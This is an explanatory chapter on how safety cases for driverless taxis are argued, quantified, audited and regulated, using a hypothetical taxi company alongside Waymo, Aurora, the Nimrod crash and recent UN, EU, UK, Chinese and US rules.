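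A report from a group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a much higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the finding. Waymo says no public data allow a reliable comparison with professional drivers across different types of crash. Waymo is also hard to compare with its direct competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies do not have to report their mileage and that only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

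Both sides agree that the evidence on deaths is incomplete. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* (2024) that, at the rate its fleet was then driving, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matched human drivers. The fleet is now much larger, but in August 2026 Yoshida and Koopman still thought the industry was hundreds of millions of miles short. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

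In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a two-car crash counts once for each driver. By a rough calculation, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes at that rate over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category, so at most three were fatal, apart from any for which it could not get a police report. Three would be half the human number, but Waymo could show an improvement at the 95% level only if it had been in no more than one fatal crash.

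## The argument: how claims are joined to evidence

The taxi company now has a pedestrian target, a log of supervised driving, thousands of simulated runs and reports from the test track. The argument is the reasoning from these results to the top-level goal, and it has to withstand scrutiny from a skeptical reader.

### One small argument in three formats

In one track test, a dummy slides out from behind a van, 40 feet ahead of a taxi doing 20 miles an hour. The engineers repeat this 60 times on a dry surface, and the taxi always stops within 36 feet. They want to conclude that the taxis will stop in time for people. Here is that argument in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme.

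| Format | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| CAE | Claim | At 20 miles an hour, the taxi stops in time for a person who steps out 40 feet ahead |
| | Argument | The track test reproduces this situation, so the taxi will do the same on the street |
| | Evidence | Track report: 60 runs, longest stop 36 feet |
| GSN | Goal | At 20 miles an hour, the taxi stops in time for a person who steps out 40 feet ahead |
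| | Context | Release 1, dry road |
| | Assumption | The software detects a person as quickly as it detects the dummy |
| | Solution | Track report: 60 runs, longest stop 36 feet |
| Toulmin | Claim | At 20 miles an hour, the taxi stops in time for a person who steps out 40 feet ahead |
| | Grounds | It stopped within 36 feet in all 60 track runs |
| | Warrant | A taxi that stops for a dummy on the track will stop for a person on the street |
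| | Rebuttal | Unless the road is wet, or the person is harder to detect than the dummy |

In CAE, an "argument" is a single bridging rule, although people also use the word for the whole structure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The taxi stops within 36 feet" meets this definition, but "braking performance" does not.

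GSN is a diagram in which the elements are linked boxes. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study for Britain's research assessment exercise, reports that the project behind GSN first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases, but engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. GSN therefore places a large goal above smaller ones, and a box called a strategy explains how the engineers divided it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the current version.

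Toulmin's rebuttal is useful because it requires the writer to state when the conclusion would fail. The basic forms of CAE and GSN have no box for a rebuttal, so a missing one is easy to overlook.

### Ways to split a claim

The taxi company has split its top-level goal by hazard, with one claim about pedestrians hidden by vans and another about doors that trap passengers. It could instead split a claim by component, such as sensors, software and brakes, or by life-cycle stage. Splitting by stage would produce separate claims that the requirements are right, that engineers built the taxi to meet them, that tests confirmed this, and that staff operate and maintain it properly.

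Each way of splitting a claim tends to miss something different. A split by hazard often misses combinations of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that two hazards need at least three claims, because both may occur at once. A taxi might cope with either a hidden pedestrian or a failed camera, but not with both at once. A split by component can miss interactions, such as the one between a slow video link and a remote assistant. A split by life-cycle stage can miss a mistake in the requirements, because the builders and testers all work from the same faulty document.

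Anyone who splits a claim into parts must therefore also claim that the parts cover the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby call this additional claim a sideclaim. In GSN, engineers can mark such a step with a small black square, which refers the reader to a separate argument. Hawkins and colleagues put a square on the list of hazardous scenarios, because showing that the system handles every scenario on the list proves little if the list is poor.

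Large cases split the argument in several ways. Hawkins and colleagues first separate operation inside the intended conditions from operation outside them. For the taxis, a trip on which it starts to snow would fall outside. For operation inside those conditions, they argue that the design deals with every hazardous scenario, and then work down through the design level by level. At each level, each safety requirement needs direct evidence, support from the level below, or both.

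### Three published structures

Waymo builds its case around its acceptance criteria. For each criterion, Favarò and colleagues use two subclaims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that there is credible evidence that the system meets it. Both are needed because a company can have excellent evidence that its system meets an unreasonable criterion.

Waymo writes its arguments in plain-language tables because it values ease of use and upkeep over formal notation. The two subclaims for the taxi company's pedestrian target could look like this in Waymo's columns.

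| Context | Argument | Evidence | Limits | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 taxis, streets up to 40 miles an hour, no snow | The target of 0.1 injuries per million miles is reasonable because it is half the rate for the city's human drivers | Police crash records and mileage data | The records omit unreported crashes | The company could have used a national average. Rejected because more people walk in this city |
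| As above | Simulation gives credible evidence that release 1 meets the target | 3,000 simulated runs and a set of track tests | The runs cover only people who step out from behind parked vehicles | Real driving would be more realistic. Rejected because 3,000 real cases would take 60 million miles |

Waymo also has a procedure, called a case credibility assessment, for judging the case as a whole. Reviewers work down from the goal, asking whether each criterion is reasonable and whether all of them together support the goal without a logical fallacy. They also work up from the evidence, asking how rigorous the engineering was, how consistently staff followed the process, and whether the tests covered everything relevant. Audits and experience from the fleet help show whether staff work as the case describes. Waymo has published the empty template and an outline for one test method, but no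 completed tables.

Aurora's framework starts from five subclaims that define "acceptably safe", one of which is that the company is trustworthy. According to Wagner and Carlan, the structure came from Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora bought in 2021, and Aurora has published its top four levels in GSN.

Each claim has a number and should have a single owner. Claim G5.1.1.1.3, for example, is that Aurora's staff continually review industry standards and document how far the company follows them. Beuse and Lieu explain that the claim deliberately names no standards, so that Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. But an outsider who reads the claim cannot tell which standards Aurora follows.

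The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework is a template for any developer. Wagner and Carlan published its first nine levels. The top-level claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operational design domain, and three pillars support it. "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety culture and management. "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and relies partly on fault trees that predict how often each cause of a hazard will occur. "Operate It Right" requires the developer to show that operating restrictions are in force and that the causes occur about as often on the road as predicted.

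Waymo's structure requires someone to defend every acceptance criterion, which makes it hard to include a weak one unnoticed. Aurora's structure and the open framework draw more attention to the company behind the vehicle. But most of the open framework's published claims concern processes, and a company can follow a good process and still produce an unsafe vehicle. The framework's comparison of fault trees with road data is therefore one of its most valuable parts, because the data can show that the engineers' analysis was wrong.

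### The pedestrian argument, from goal to evidence

The taxi company borrows Waymo's two subclaims and Aurora's numbering. Its argument about pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles has ten claims.

| No. | Claim | Supports | Basis |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service poses no unreasonable risk in its stated use | – | Claims 2 and 3, and similar claims for other hazards |
| 2 | A limit of 0.1 pedestrian injuries per million miles is reasonable | 1 | City crash records, and the reasons for halving the human rate |
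| 3 | The service stays within that limit | 1 | Claim 4 |
| 4 | People stepping out from behind parked vehicles account for at most 0.05 injuries per million miles | 3 | Claims 5 and 6 |
| 5 | This situation arises about 50 times per million miles | 4 | Log of a million supervised miles |
| 6 | At most one such situation in 1,000 ends in an injury | 4 | 3,000 simulated situations without an injury, and claims 7 to 10 |
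| 7 | The taxi slows to 20 miles an hour beside vehicles that hide the pavement | 6 | Requirement check, and speeds recorded on the road |
| 8 | The software registers a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds | 6 | Tests on images that the developers have not seen |
| 9 | From 20 miles an hour, the taxi stops within 36 feet | 6 | 60 track runs |
| 10 | The simulator predicts correctly what happens when someone steps out | 6 | Predictions recorded before the track runs, then compared with the results |

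A reader can trace the argument down from the top claim to the evidence, or up from a piece of evidence to the claims it supports. For example, the track report supports claim 9, which helps to justify the simulation behind claim 6. Claims 5 and 6 together give the 0.05 in claim 4.

This looks tidy, but it has at least three faults.

The gap is between claims 3 and 4. Claim 3 covers every pedestrian the service might injure, while claim 4 covers only those who step out from behind parked vehicles. None of the ten claims covers people on a crossing when a taxi turns, or passengers who get out and walk round the front of the car. To repair this, the company adds a claim for each other kind of conflict and divides up the remaining 0.05. It might allow 0.02 for turning taxis, 0.01 for everything else on its list and 0.02 for kinds nobody has found. It also needs a sideclaim that the list is nearly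 complete, which it could support with figures on how rarely new kinds of near-miss now turn up.

Claim 5 depends on the unstated assumption that the supervised miles resemble the miles the service will drive. An engineer sorts the log by time of day and finds that the test drivers mostly worked office hours.

| | Supervised miles | Situations | Rate per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day | 900,000 | 36 | 40 |
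| Night | 100,000 | 14 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50 | 50 |

The service expects to drive 40% of its miles at night, when people are coming out of bars and restaurants. The rate would then be 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 140, or 80 situations per million miles. If one in 1,000 ends in an injury, there would be 0.08 injuries per million miles. Adding the 0.05 set aside for other conflicts brings the total to 0.13, so the service would miss its target even though every number in the log is correct.

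The company can repair this by writing the expected mix of day and night into claim 5 and tightening claim 6. To get back to 0.05, it has to show that at most one situation in 1,600 ends in an injury. If no trial ends in an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is three divided by the number of trials, so the company needs 4,800 injury-free simulated situations instead of 3,000, and 70% of them should be at night. It also needs more test driving at night, because fourteen night-time cases are too few for a reliable rate.

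The weak inference is in claim 10. The simulator correctly predicted where the taxi would stop for a dummy that slides along a rail at a steady speed, but real people hesitate, break into a run or turn back. The track runs are therefore good evidence that the simulated braking is accurate and poor evidence that the simulated pedestrians behave realistically.

The company could test the simulator against the supervised drives, which recorded 50 real people stepping out. It could build its model of pedestrians from half of the recordings, then check whether the simulator predicts how close each person in the other half came to the taxi. It would have to treat separately any case in which the safety driver took over. If real people come closer than simulated ones, the engineers must correct the model and run all 4,800 situations again.

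### Defeaters and the Assurance 2.0 method

All three faults are defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Defeaters are most useful when they are specific. An engineer can design a test in response to "the simulated pedestrians never turn back", but can't act on "simulation is never perfect".

Bloomfield and Rushby have made the search for defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0. Reviewers check that the logic is sound and the evidence suitable, and they look for defeaters. They must either answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. The argument passes only if no credible new information would change the verdict. This standard is demanding, and how well reviewers apply it depends on their imagination. Before the engineer sorted the log by time of day, reviewers might have believed that the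 taxi company's argument met the standard.

The method also separates what a test measured from what the result means. Hardly anyone will dispute a measurement such as "the taxi stopped within 36 feet in 60 runs." Most of the doubt is about whether it supports the more useful claim that "the taxi stops in time for people."

To judge that step, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a safe taxi injures someone in 1 of every 10,000 situations and an unsafe taxi in 1 of every 1,000. The safe taxi has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 varied simulated situations without an injury, and the unsafe one has a 5% chance. A clean result is about 15 times as likely from the safe taxi. If the situations are so easy that both taxis would almost certainly pass, the ratio is close to one and a clean result gives almost no support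 to the claim that the taxi is safe.

### Putting a number on confidence

Once an argument has passed these checks, Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to estimate their confidence in it, expressed as subjective probabilities that its claims are true. Reviewers assign a probability to each piece of evidence and work upwards through the claims, using a calculation that depends on how the subclaims relate to one another.

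| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reasons for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | Confidence of 95% and 90% leaves doubts of 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5% |
| Separate parts of the risk | Take an average, weighted by each part's share of the risk | Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in parts with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk gives 90.5% |
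| Steps that must all succeed | Multiply the confidence | 95% and 90% give 85.5% |

They then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. If they are only 90% sure that the two reasons in the first row are independent, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% for the better reason alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidence at every step of an argument. They now do this only in special cases, because the result is always low for a large argument, however good it is. For example, ten independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, would give 60%.

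The estimates can help a company decide how much margin to leave. Suppose the taxi company is 90% confident in its argument that the service injures at most 0.1 pedestrians per million miles, and thinks the rate could be 0.4 if the argument is wrong. It should then plan for a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.13. This is above the target of 0.1 but below the human benchmark of 0.2, which gives the company a further reason to set its target at half the benchmark.

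People may put too much trust in a precise figure that rests on guesses. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier techniques. They changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples to look for absurd results, and found them for nine of the techniques. The other three had no worked example suitable for this test.

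One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard turned from good to bad, the score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other 20 outweighed it. When they then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, the score dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed. Another technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe, and still gave 86% after they cut the confidence that the system's hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1%. A third technique could give very high confidence in a hazard log compiled by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another, because the checker was independent and the company had records about the competence of both.

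Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on these techniques for quantifying confidence to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also noted that few of the inventors explained how to use the result, so a reader who learns that confidence is 80% does not know whether that is enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these absurdities because reviewers would reject an argument with an untrustworthy hazard list before calculating anything. If reviewers did calculate the overall confidence, they would multiply 90% confidence in the hazard claims by 0.1% confidence in the list and get 0.09%.

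This answers the hazard-list example well, but the 21-hazard example only in part. If 20 equally weighted hazards score 95% and one scores 50%, Bloomfield and Rushby's average is still 93%, so protection depends on reviewers noticing the low score and stopping. Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that different analysts reach similar figures and that low figures go with more accidents, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not provide. They recommend the numbers only to supplement the other checks, for purposes such as comparing two arguments or finding where one is weakest. The taxi company can use them in this way, but it should not treat a total above 90% as a reason to launch.

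### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, objects to the very practice of arguing that a system is safe. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. An engineer asked to show that the taxis are safe will look for tests that they pass, and the regulator who reads the case may pick up the same outlook instead of challenging it. Writing the argument also takes time. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to bring it about, and gives the Nimrod aircraft as an example.

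Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject criticisms that assume companies write them only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Others doubt that this bias is peculiar to safety cases. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked on an engineers' mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems and noticed no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. These are only the impressions of experienced people, but they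 suggest that switching to another form of certification would not cure the bias. A company that writes a safety case still has to deal with it.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that Leveson's criticism may apply to their structure. In response, they added the last two columns of Waymo's table, which cover limits and counter-arguments. Authors have to name alternatives to their approach and explain why they rejected them.

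The column for limits is probably the more useful of the two, because an author can write down a weakness without having to explain it away. In the counter-argument column, the author always rebuts the objection. Suppose someone at the taxi company had suggested doing half of the supervised driving at night. The author could have recorded the suggestion and rejected it because more people are on the streets by day. That may be true, but people stepped out in front of the taxis more than three times as often per mile at night. The author would have answered the right question wrongly, although a later reviewer could at least have checked the answer.

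The software company BlackBerry QNX goes further and reverses the task. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe* and to record every doubt, which the team then tries to eliminate. The engineers' bias now helps them find faults. This is a better answer to Leveson than an extra column, but it is one company's account of its own method, and the team can still be too quick to declare a doubt eliminated, especially close to a launch.

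The taxi company can combine the two remedies by keeping Waymo's columns and having an engineer who did not write the argument explain how a taxi will hit a pedestrian. It also records what changed in response to each doubt. After the question about night driving, the company changed claims 5 and 6, added 1,800 simulated runs and put the test drivers on late shifts. If the record showed many doubts but no changes, probably nobody had taken the job seriously.

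## Independent review and audit before deployment

The engineer who argued that a taxi would hit a pedestrian and the engineer who argued that it wouldn't both work for the company and know the launch date, which may influence their judgment. Before the service opens, the company needs a review by people who did not build the taxis or write the safety case. It also has to decide what the reviewers should check, because companies use "independent audit" to describe very different amounts of work.

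### Argument, evidence and process

A reviewer who checks the argument reads the case for gaps in its reasoning. Such a reviewer could have noticed, without opening a test log, that the taxi company's case moved from covering all pedestrians to covering only those who step out from behind parked vehicles.

An assessor who checks the evidence has to examine the data behind the reports. Suppose the assessor asks for the raw data from the track test and finds 63 runs instead of 60. The engineers left out three because a camera cable had come loose. In one of those runs, the dummy slid out 40 feet ahead of the taxi, which took 41 feet to stop. The engineers regarded the cable as a problem with the test, but a cable can also come loose on the street. The company has to secure it and repeat all the runs before it can rely on the result.

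Random sampling is a poor way to find a single hidden failure. The taxi company's case depends on there being no injuries in 4,800 simulated situations. If one situation ended in an injury and someone mislabelled it, an assessor who opened 300 at random would have about a 6% chance of finding it. The assessor would do better to recount the injuries in all 4,800 automatically and use the sample to check that the counting program works.

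A process audit compares what staff do with what the company's procedures require. An auditor could confirm from dated records that the company set its target of 0.1 pedestrian injuries per million miles before anyone saw the results. This would rule out the possibility that the company chose the target to fit the results, but the target could still be wrong.

### Degrees of independence

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, defines grades of independence for reviewers. At the lowest grade, someone other than the author must do the check. At the next, the reviewer must come from another team and have a different immediate boss. At the highest, the reviewer must be independent of the department that did the work with regard to management, resources and authority over the release.

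Even a reviewer at the highest grade can be an employee, whose job may depend on the product's success. An outside assessor has other clients, but the developer usually chooses and pays them. A regulator does not need the developer's business, though its staff may know less about the technology than the people they question. The taxi company therefore has good reason to use insiders, who know where to look, as well as outsiders, who have less to lose by objecting.

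UL 4600 requires developers to audit their own conformity to the standard and to have an independent assessor check it. The assessor judges conformity, not the safety of the vehicle, and can work for the developer if the two are sufficiently separate. Beuse and Lieu note that the standard emphasises repeatable assessment of how thorough a safety case is, so two competent assessors should reach similar verdicts.

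The standard also does not cover road tests of prototypes with human operators on board, so Aurora had to write additional claims for them. The taxi company likewise needed a separate safety argument before it began its million supervised miles, and an assessor who used only UL 4600 would not have asked for one.

### Reviews inside and outside the companies

Favarò and colleagues explain that certified safety experts lead the team that writes Waymo's safety case. The writers do not run the test methods that the case describes. Other specialists in the company, including the owners of the methods, check that the case describes the methods and their limits correctly. A third internal reviewer then looks for bias. Writers find it easier to spot reasons for doubt when they are not defending their own work, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

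Waymo has also hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced the first review, which covered only its programme for working with emergency services. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) reported two more audits, carried out over several months. For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to see whether they applied the policies consistently. They found that Waymo followed all the guidance in a document from AVSC, an industry consortium, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

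TÜV SÜD mainly audited Waymo's processes. Waymo reported no verdict from the auditor on whether the company's twelve targets are strict enough, or whether the evidence shows that its cars meet them.

The other audit covered remote assistance and included a site visit of several days. TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's policies and practices matched the consortium's guidance. A month later, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed the remote staff. The auditors may have been right about everything they checked, because a company can follow good practice for ordinary requests and still have too few people for a citywide emergency. But the audit did not prove that remote assistance would cope with one.

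Gatik, a developer of driverless delivery trucks, promised to go further. Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024) reported that the company had commissioned an outside audit of its safety case for removing human drivers and would publish the findings. Auditors who examine the case itself can question the argument and the evidence as well as the process, and if the company publishes their objections, outsiders can judge how thorough the audit was.

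Beuse and Lieu believe every developer should share its safety case openly. Outsiders can check how the claims in Aurora's published framework fit together, but not the hundreds of pieces of evidence meant to support them. Few people would have time to read it all, so Beuse and Lieu favour a summary report. HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed something similar for British regulators, because the full cases might be impractical to scrutinise.

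A summary makes review manageable, but the developer decides what goes into it. No summary of the taxi company's case would have included the three missing track runs, because they were not even in the test report. A reviewer who starts with a summary needs the right to demand any of the underlying material.

### What the law requires

The most ambitious international rules are not yet fully in force. On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted them in two versions, a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN Regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption. The formal notice (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object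 to the UN Regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises draft rules that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and run a safety management system. This system is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk. The draft calls for periodic independent audits of the system, both internal and external. Authorities could also demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests if they want more support for a safety claim.

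The rules set no numerical standard of performance. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The protection they give will therefore depend heavily on how well the authorities review what manufacturers submit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to harmonise the audits of management systems and to require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

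The EU regulates automated driving systems under Regulation 2022/1426. According to its preamble, these systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Before approving a vehicle, the authority assesses this documentation and audits the manufacturer's safety management system.

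In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This gives engineers a strong reason to report unfavourable test runs. Ministers have yet to settle much of the detail, and the safety principles were still a draft when ITS UK responded to them in September 2026.

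China plans to introduce a safety standard for automated driving systems in July 2027. Its representative told the UN forum that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. In Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), Li Jun, an engineer at Tsinghua University, said that regulators were moving from checklists to asking companies why a system is safe within its operating conditions, what data and assumptions support that conclusion, and what risk remains. Manufacturers will also be legally required to monitor their vehicles and report on them after launch.

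US federal law does not require a developer to submit a safety case before launch. NHTSA (2024) proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which applicants would have provided independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2026, citing public comments and progress on other work. It is now collecting ideas for voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period ends in July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

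The US voted for the UN rules, but Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not write them into domestic regulations. Instead, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency began work in March on performance requirements for automated driving. Under US law, such requirements must be objective, and manufacturers must be able to test for them. A rule that a car must stop for a dummy 40 feet ahead would meet these conditions much better than a rule that its safety argument must be convincing.

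NHTSA does review some vehicles in advance. A company needs an exemption to sell or commercially operate a vehicle that does not meet all existing standards, many of which assume a human driver. The agency must publish notice of the application, invite comments and publish its decision. It can allow a small operation first and expand it later. A driverless car that meets existing standards needs no exemption, no matter how new its software is.

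States can require more. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and the utilities commission decides whether they may carry the public. The commission approved Waymo for four programmes between July 2019 and August 2023, according to the company's public filing to update its passenger safety plan (Waymo, 2024). Such a plan is narrower than a safety case, which must also cover people outside the car. According to Holland & Knight (2026), US transportation secretary Sean Duffy wants mandatory safety management systems but also a voluntary federal pilot programme that could override state laws.

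| Review | Who reviews | When | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's internal review | Method owners, other specialists and a third internal reviewer | While staff develop the safety case | The review method, but not the completed case |
| Waymo's outside audits | TÜV SÜD | 2024 and 2025, when the cars were already carrying the public | Waymo's account of the results |
| Gatik's outside audit | A third party that Gatik commissioned | Announced in 2024, as Gatik prepared to remove its drivers | Gatik promised to publish the findings |
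| Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance | The Dutch vehicle authority | Before approval in April 2026 | The approval, but not the safety review |
| British authorisation | The Department for Transport, for the Secretary of State | Before a vehicle may legally drive itself | Draft safety principles so far |
| US federal exemption | NHTSA | Before commercial use of a vehicle that does not meet existing standards | Notice of the application, public comments and decision |
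| Other US driverless cars | No federal reviewer before launch | NHTSA can investigate afterwards | Crash reports and recalls |
| California passenger service | The motor vehicle department and the utilities commission | Before a driverless service carries the public | Filings such as the passenger safety plan |

### How the Nimrod's reviewers failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had paid for an independent adviser to check it.

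BAE Systems wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and QinetiQ, another defence company, was the adviser. Haddon-Cave's review, published in 2009, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot pipe. Analysts working on the safety case had listed the danger of fire in that part of the aircraft but rated it far too low. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

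BAE Systems presented the work as complete without making clear to the ministry that about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% unclassified. Anyone who read the hazard log carefully could have seen this. But QinetiQ had never established exactly what its role was, and its staff supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. The ministry's own team did not check it properly either. Because each organisation could take comfort from the other two being involved, the three layers of review gave much less protection than one careful reader would have.

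Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and written in-house by people who know how the aircraft is used. Outsiders can still review a case written this way. The ministry had paid outsiders to write the case as well as check it, and its own staff did not understand the result well enough to challenge it. The taxi company should write its own case and give the outside assessor a written list of what to check. The assessor should then sign a statement listing what they read, which tests they reran and which parts they did not examine.

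### Paid auditors and sealed files

A developer that pays for its own assessment can hire a different assessor next time if it dislikes the verdict. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues still see financial auditing as a good model. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but investors generally trust audited accounts because auditors work to common rules and the US financial regulator requires companies to follow them. Falco and colleagues treat frauds such as Enron as exceptions. For AI, they propose turning laws and best practices into audit rules that can each be checked with a yes or no.

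Such rules would make it harder for an auditor to go easy on a client, but they work best for questions of process that have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the company set its target before the test. Whether simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones is a matter of judgement, which gives a friendly auditor room to be generous. Enron is also a less reassuring exception than it seems. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit, so a harsh report could have cost Andersen more than its audit fee.

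An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that changing who pays auditors affects what they report. Economists including Esther Duflo studied the auditors who measure pollution from factories. Normally the factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging a safety case, and the experiment changed several things at once, but it shows how badly the usual arrangement can distort audit results.

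The taxi company could copy part of this by letting its insurer or the city choose the assessor, and by fixing the assessor's fee in advance. An insurer has a reason to choose a strict assessor, because it would have to pay for crashes that a lenient one failed to prevent. If the company has to choose the assessor itself, it should not leave the choice to the manager responsible for the launch date.

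An unpublished review gives outsiders little to go on, even if it is honest. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026 and then sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. FSD Supervised is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. UN Regulation No. 171, which is behind the approval, has an annex on the assessment and a model form for recording it, both listed in the version on EUR-Lex. The public therefore knows that the assessors had a procedure to follow, but not what they asked Tesla or what concerned them.

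This secrecy can affect other countries, since countries in the UN system recognise one another's approvals. When the new driverless rules were being drafted, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. One country's reviewers may therefore be the only officials who examine a system closely before it goes on sale in many other countries.

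Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of a safety case, but not all of it. Publishing it in full could help competitors copy a design or show attackers which sensor to interfere with. Engineers might also record fewer doubts if they expected the public to read them. The taxi company can publish the assessor's name, the scope of the review, the number and seriousness of the faults found, and any that remain unresolved, while keeping its code and detailed designs private.

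### How many faults reviewers find

There seems to be no published figure for the share of faults that reviewers catch in real vehicle safety cases, so it is hard to know how much evidence a favourable verdict provides. If an assessor passes 95% of good cases and 60% of bad ones, a good case is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass is weak evidence that the case is good. If the assessor passed only 10% of bad cases, a good case would be 9.5 times as likely to pass. When an assessor has never failed anyone, the public cannot tell whether all the cases were good or the assessor passes bad ones.

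The taxi company can at least estimate how many faults its own reviewers have missed. It gives the case to two reviewers who do not talk to each other. One finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, of which six are the same. The second reviewer has found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total:

> estimated total faults ≈ faults found by A × faults found by B ÷ faults found by both

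The reviewers have found 16 different faults between them, so about four probably remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and software engineers have used it on code inspections. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because some faults are easier to see than others and reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same ones. Two braking experts might agree on nearly everything and never ask how remote staff would cope with a power cut. The company should pick reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a braking engineer and someone who has run an emergency call centre.

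The company can also plant faults in a copy of the case and count how many the reviewers find. It could remove the night-time figures from the driving log, or add a track report that covers the wrong software version. If reviewers find only four out of ten planted faults, a clean report from them is weak evidence that the case is sound. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so even finding all ten would not show that the reviewers had caught every real fault. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted faults so that none ends up in the case the company uses to approve the launch.

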